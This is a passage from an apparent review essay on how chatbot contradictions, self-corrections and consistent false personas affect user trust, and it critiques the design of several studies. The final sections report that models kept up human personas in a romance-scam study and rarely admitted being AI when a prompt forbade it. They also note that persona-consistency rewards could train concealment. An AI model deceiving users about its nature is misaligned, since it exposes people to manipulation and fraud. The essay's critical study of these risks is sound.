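The total fell by 34.5 to 40.6% across six kinds of identity error. Li and colleagues conclude that identity errors damage trust more than logical errors or inconsistent answers do.

Inconsistent answers, the fault closest to a plain contradiction, lost the model more tasks than the number error did. However, the survey didn't specify the question, so respondents may have imagined a model that changed its answer about a date or a diagnosis. For general questions, claiming to be another model did no more harm than inconsistency. For creative writing, inconsistency did no harm, perhaps because people want different ideas each time.

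There are two reasons not to rely on the exact ranking. The questionnaire lists the number error first, then inconsistency, then the identity errors, and the paper doesn't mention shuffling them, so respondents may have become more critical with each fault they read about. The number error was also a single arithmetic mistake, which many people may consider unimportant for writing a story.

When a model gives the wrong identity, users may also suspect its developer of misconduct. When asked why a model might make this mistake, 30% of respondents chose plagiarism of other models. About half said such errors made them disappointed with the developer. They may therefore be reacting to "I am ChatGPT" from a different model more because they suspect copying than because of the contradiction.

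Task choices are also an indirect measure of trust. When the model claimed abilities it didn't have, the number of people willing to use it for entertainment rose by 31%, presumably because they found the idea funny. The reported number of people who used LLMs for help with writing is also inconsistent, at 86 in the text and 120 in the table.

### Opinions that change

In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026), 83 participants talked to one of three versions of GPT-3.5 about whether economic growth helps the environment. The first version gave arguments on both sides, the second always agreed with the participant and the third always disagreed. Each participant then discussed the same topic with a person and afterwards rated their trust in the chatbot.

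| Chatbot | Participants | Trust, from 1 to 7 | Participants who changed their opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 5.49 | 31% |
| Agreeing | 27 | 5.17 | 33% |
| Opposing | 27 | 4.56 | 59% |

Based on the published averages and standard deviations, trust in the opposing chatbot was about 1.3 standard deviations lower than trust in the balanced one and about 0.8 lower than trust in the agreeing one. These differences are large, but they measure the effect of disagreement. The trust questions also covered impartiality, and a chatbot that always takes the opposite side will naturally score badly on that.

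There is much less evidence about contradiction. Two of the 27 people who talked to the opposing chatbot complained that it changed its position. Song and colleagues explain that a chatbot designed to oppose the user has to switch sides whenever the user does. That does not explain the remark they quote, from a participant who found the chatbot unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once".

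A good argument can justify a chatbot changing its answer. But if it changes its answer after one challenge, when the user has offered no new argument, the user is left unsure whether it had any grounds for its first answer.

The opposing chatbot was also the least trusted and the most influential. More than half of the participants who talked to it changed their opinion, significantly more than with the balanced chatbot. Researchers therefore can't treat a change of opinion as a measure of trust.

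### Testing contradiction alone

None of these studies varies contradiction while keeping everything else the same. An experiment that did so could remove the false claim to be human by using an openly fictional character, because participants would then know that both "I have two dogs" and "I have no pets" were made up.

All participants would have the same conversation apart from one remark near the end. In one group, the character would mention its two dogs again. In another, it would say that it had no pets. In a third, it would say that it had no pets, then acknowledge the contradiction and correct it. The character's tone and its advice on other subjects would be the same in every group. The researchers would then ask participants whether they had noticed a conflict, since an unnoticed contradiction can't affect trust in the usual way.

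They would then measure trust with a questionnaire and also directly, for example by whether participants followed the character's advice. Ratings of how human the character seemed wouldn't be a good measure of trust. People also contradicted themselves in PICon's interviews, so a contradiction could make a chatbot seem more human while making its advice seem less reliable.

Such a study would need more people than the studies above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations between two groups at the 5% significance level, researchers need about 44 people per group. For a difference of 0.3, which seems plausible for a single passing remark about a dog, they need about 175 per group.

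### Correcting a mistake openly

A correction also contradicts an earlier statement, but the speaker acknowledges the conflict and tells the listener which statement to believe. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, tested whether it matters who makes the correction.

Researchers recruited 120 people to chat with Drew, a friendly chatbot. After some small talk, Drew made a false statement about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later, Drew corrected the statement for one group, an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry corrected it for another, and a web page corrected it for the third. The test statistics imply that the main analysis included 102 people. All ratings used seven-point scales.

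| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Average fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |

All three corrections were about equally effective at changing beliefs. Drew seemed more trustworthy after correcting itself than after a correction by the expert (a difference of 0.61 standard deviations) or by the web page (0.64). The confidence intervals are wide, ranging from 0.18 to 1.44 points for the comparison with the expert.

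The experiment doesn't support Sen and Lee's claim that self-correction repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, because Drew made a mistake with every group and trust wasn't measured beforehand. Trust may have fallen in all three groups, but less in one. The mistake was also corrected in every group, so the results don't show whether Drew gained anything by admitting an error that nobody else would have pointed out. The people whom Drew corrected also spent longer talking to Drew, which could have raised their ratings.

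Sen and Lee cite an earlier study by Bluvstein and colleagues that did include error-free agents. People saw the agents that corrected themselves as more humanlike and more capable than the error-free ones, but neither rating measures trust.

The results may not carry over to contradictory self-descriptions either. Several participants excused Drew because they thought it had made an honest mistake. A person can easily be mistaken about spinach, but hardly about whether they own dogs. If a chatbot says "I told you I had two greyhounds, but I have no pets", the user may conclude that it made the dogs up. Research on trust repair, which Sen and Lee draw on, separates failures of competence from failures of honesty. An invented pet looks more like a failure of honesty, and a correction may do less to restore trust after one.

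An assistant's correction of something it remembers about the user is closer to the spinach case. When an assistant says "I asked about both your greyhounds, but you told me that one died", it admits a lapse of memory that the user can check. The experiment had only one mistake and one correction, so it doesn't show how users would react if an assistant had to apologise for the same lapse every week.

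Users may also trust a system more than they should because it corrects itself. The researchers had planned both Drew's mistake and its correction, but one participant took the correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". A user can learn from a correction that one statement was false, but not whether the system will be more accurate in future.

### Consistent personas that are false

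Drew also told participants that Italian was its favourite cuisine, as part of small talk meant to build a bond with them, and never corrected the claim. The bond formed quickly. Social attraction to Drew averaged more than 6 out of 7 in every group, and one participant said "I forgot that Drew was AI".

Among the people Drew corrected, those who had disclosed more about themselves changed their beliefs more (a correlation of 0.38). There was almost no such link in the other two groups. In this experiment, the bond helped people accept a true correction. It could presumably also help a chatbot spread a false statement, but the researchers didn't test that.

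Once users find a fault in a chatbot, their bond with it can also make them distrust it. One participant in the expert group suspected Drew of "being super friendly to cover up the fact that they wanted to lie".

A false self-description can make people more open as well. *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) compared two chatbots. One called itself a stranger that wouldn't remember what people said, and the other called itself a companion that would. When the first conversation was about loneliness, people felt more comfortable confiding in the stranger. When it was about hobbies, the difference was not significant.

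The software logged both groups' messages for debugging and to count words, although the research team didn't read them. The promise to forget was therefore misleading about the system as a whole, and nothing in the conversation would have revealed this. Cox and colleagues report on comfort rather than trust, but their result shows that a consistent but misleading account can influence what people are willing to share.

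Invented professional experience could do more harm, because users may rely on it when they decide whether to follow advice. Diep cites an experiment in which an authoritative style increased trust in a chatbot's answers, but warns that this doesn't show what effect an invented career would have. A test would have to give two groups the same medical advice, one group from an AI and the other from a supposed neurosurgeon with a consistent life story.

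Deliberate deception shows most clearly that consistency is not a virtue in itself. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a study of romance scams, three leading models told to keep up a human persona never admitted to being AI when asked. They would score well for consistency on that point, and greater consistency about the persona's job and family would make a scam harder to detect.

The EU's AI Act and California's BOT Act require services to tell people when they are talking to an AI, but according to Gausen and colleagues, these laws give little guidance on what a system should say during a conversation. They propose that a chatbot may stay in character when a user asks about its role, for example "Are you a maths tutor?" or "Are you my girlfriend?", but must answer truthfully if asked whether it is human or an AI.

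Under this rule, a character with two greyhounds and a hospital job could talk about both for months without contradicting its profile. It would break character only if the user sincerely asked whether it was human. Its answer would contradict the character's earlier remarks, so a consistency test would need to exempt it. Without that exemption, a reward that penalises every departure from the persona would train the model to hide that it is an AI.

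Diep found that adding "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt raised the share of answers that acknowledged being an AI from 22.7% to 66.6%. A general instruction to prioritise honesty raised it only to 26.2%. The model kept its role in both cases, so a developer can allow honest answers without giving up the character.

Instructing a model in its prompt to disclose that it is an AI works only if the prompt's writer wants users to know. When Gausen and colleagues added this instruction to prompts that also forbade disclosure, the models admitted to being AI less than 25% of the time. They therefore recommend that developers train models to disclose or add filters that detect when a user asks whether they are talking to an AI, although an attacker may be able to get around a filter too. Both measures would protect only users who ask.
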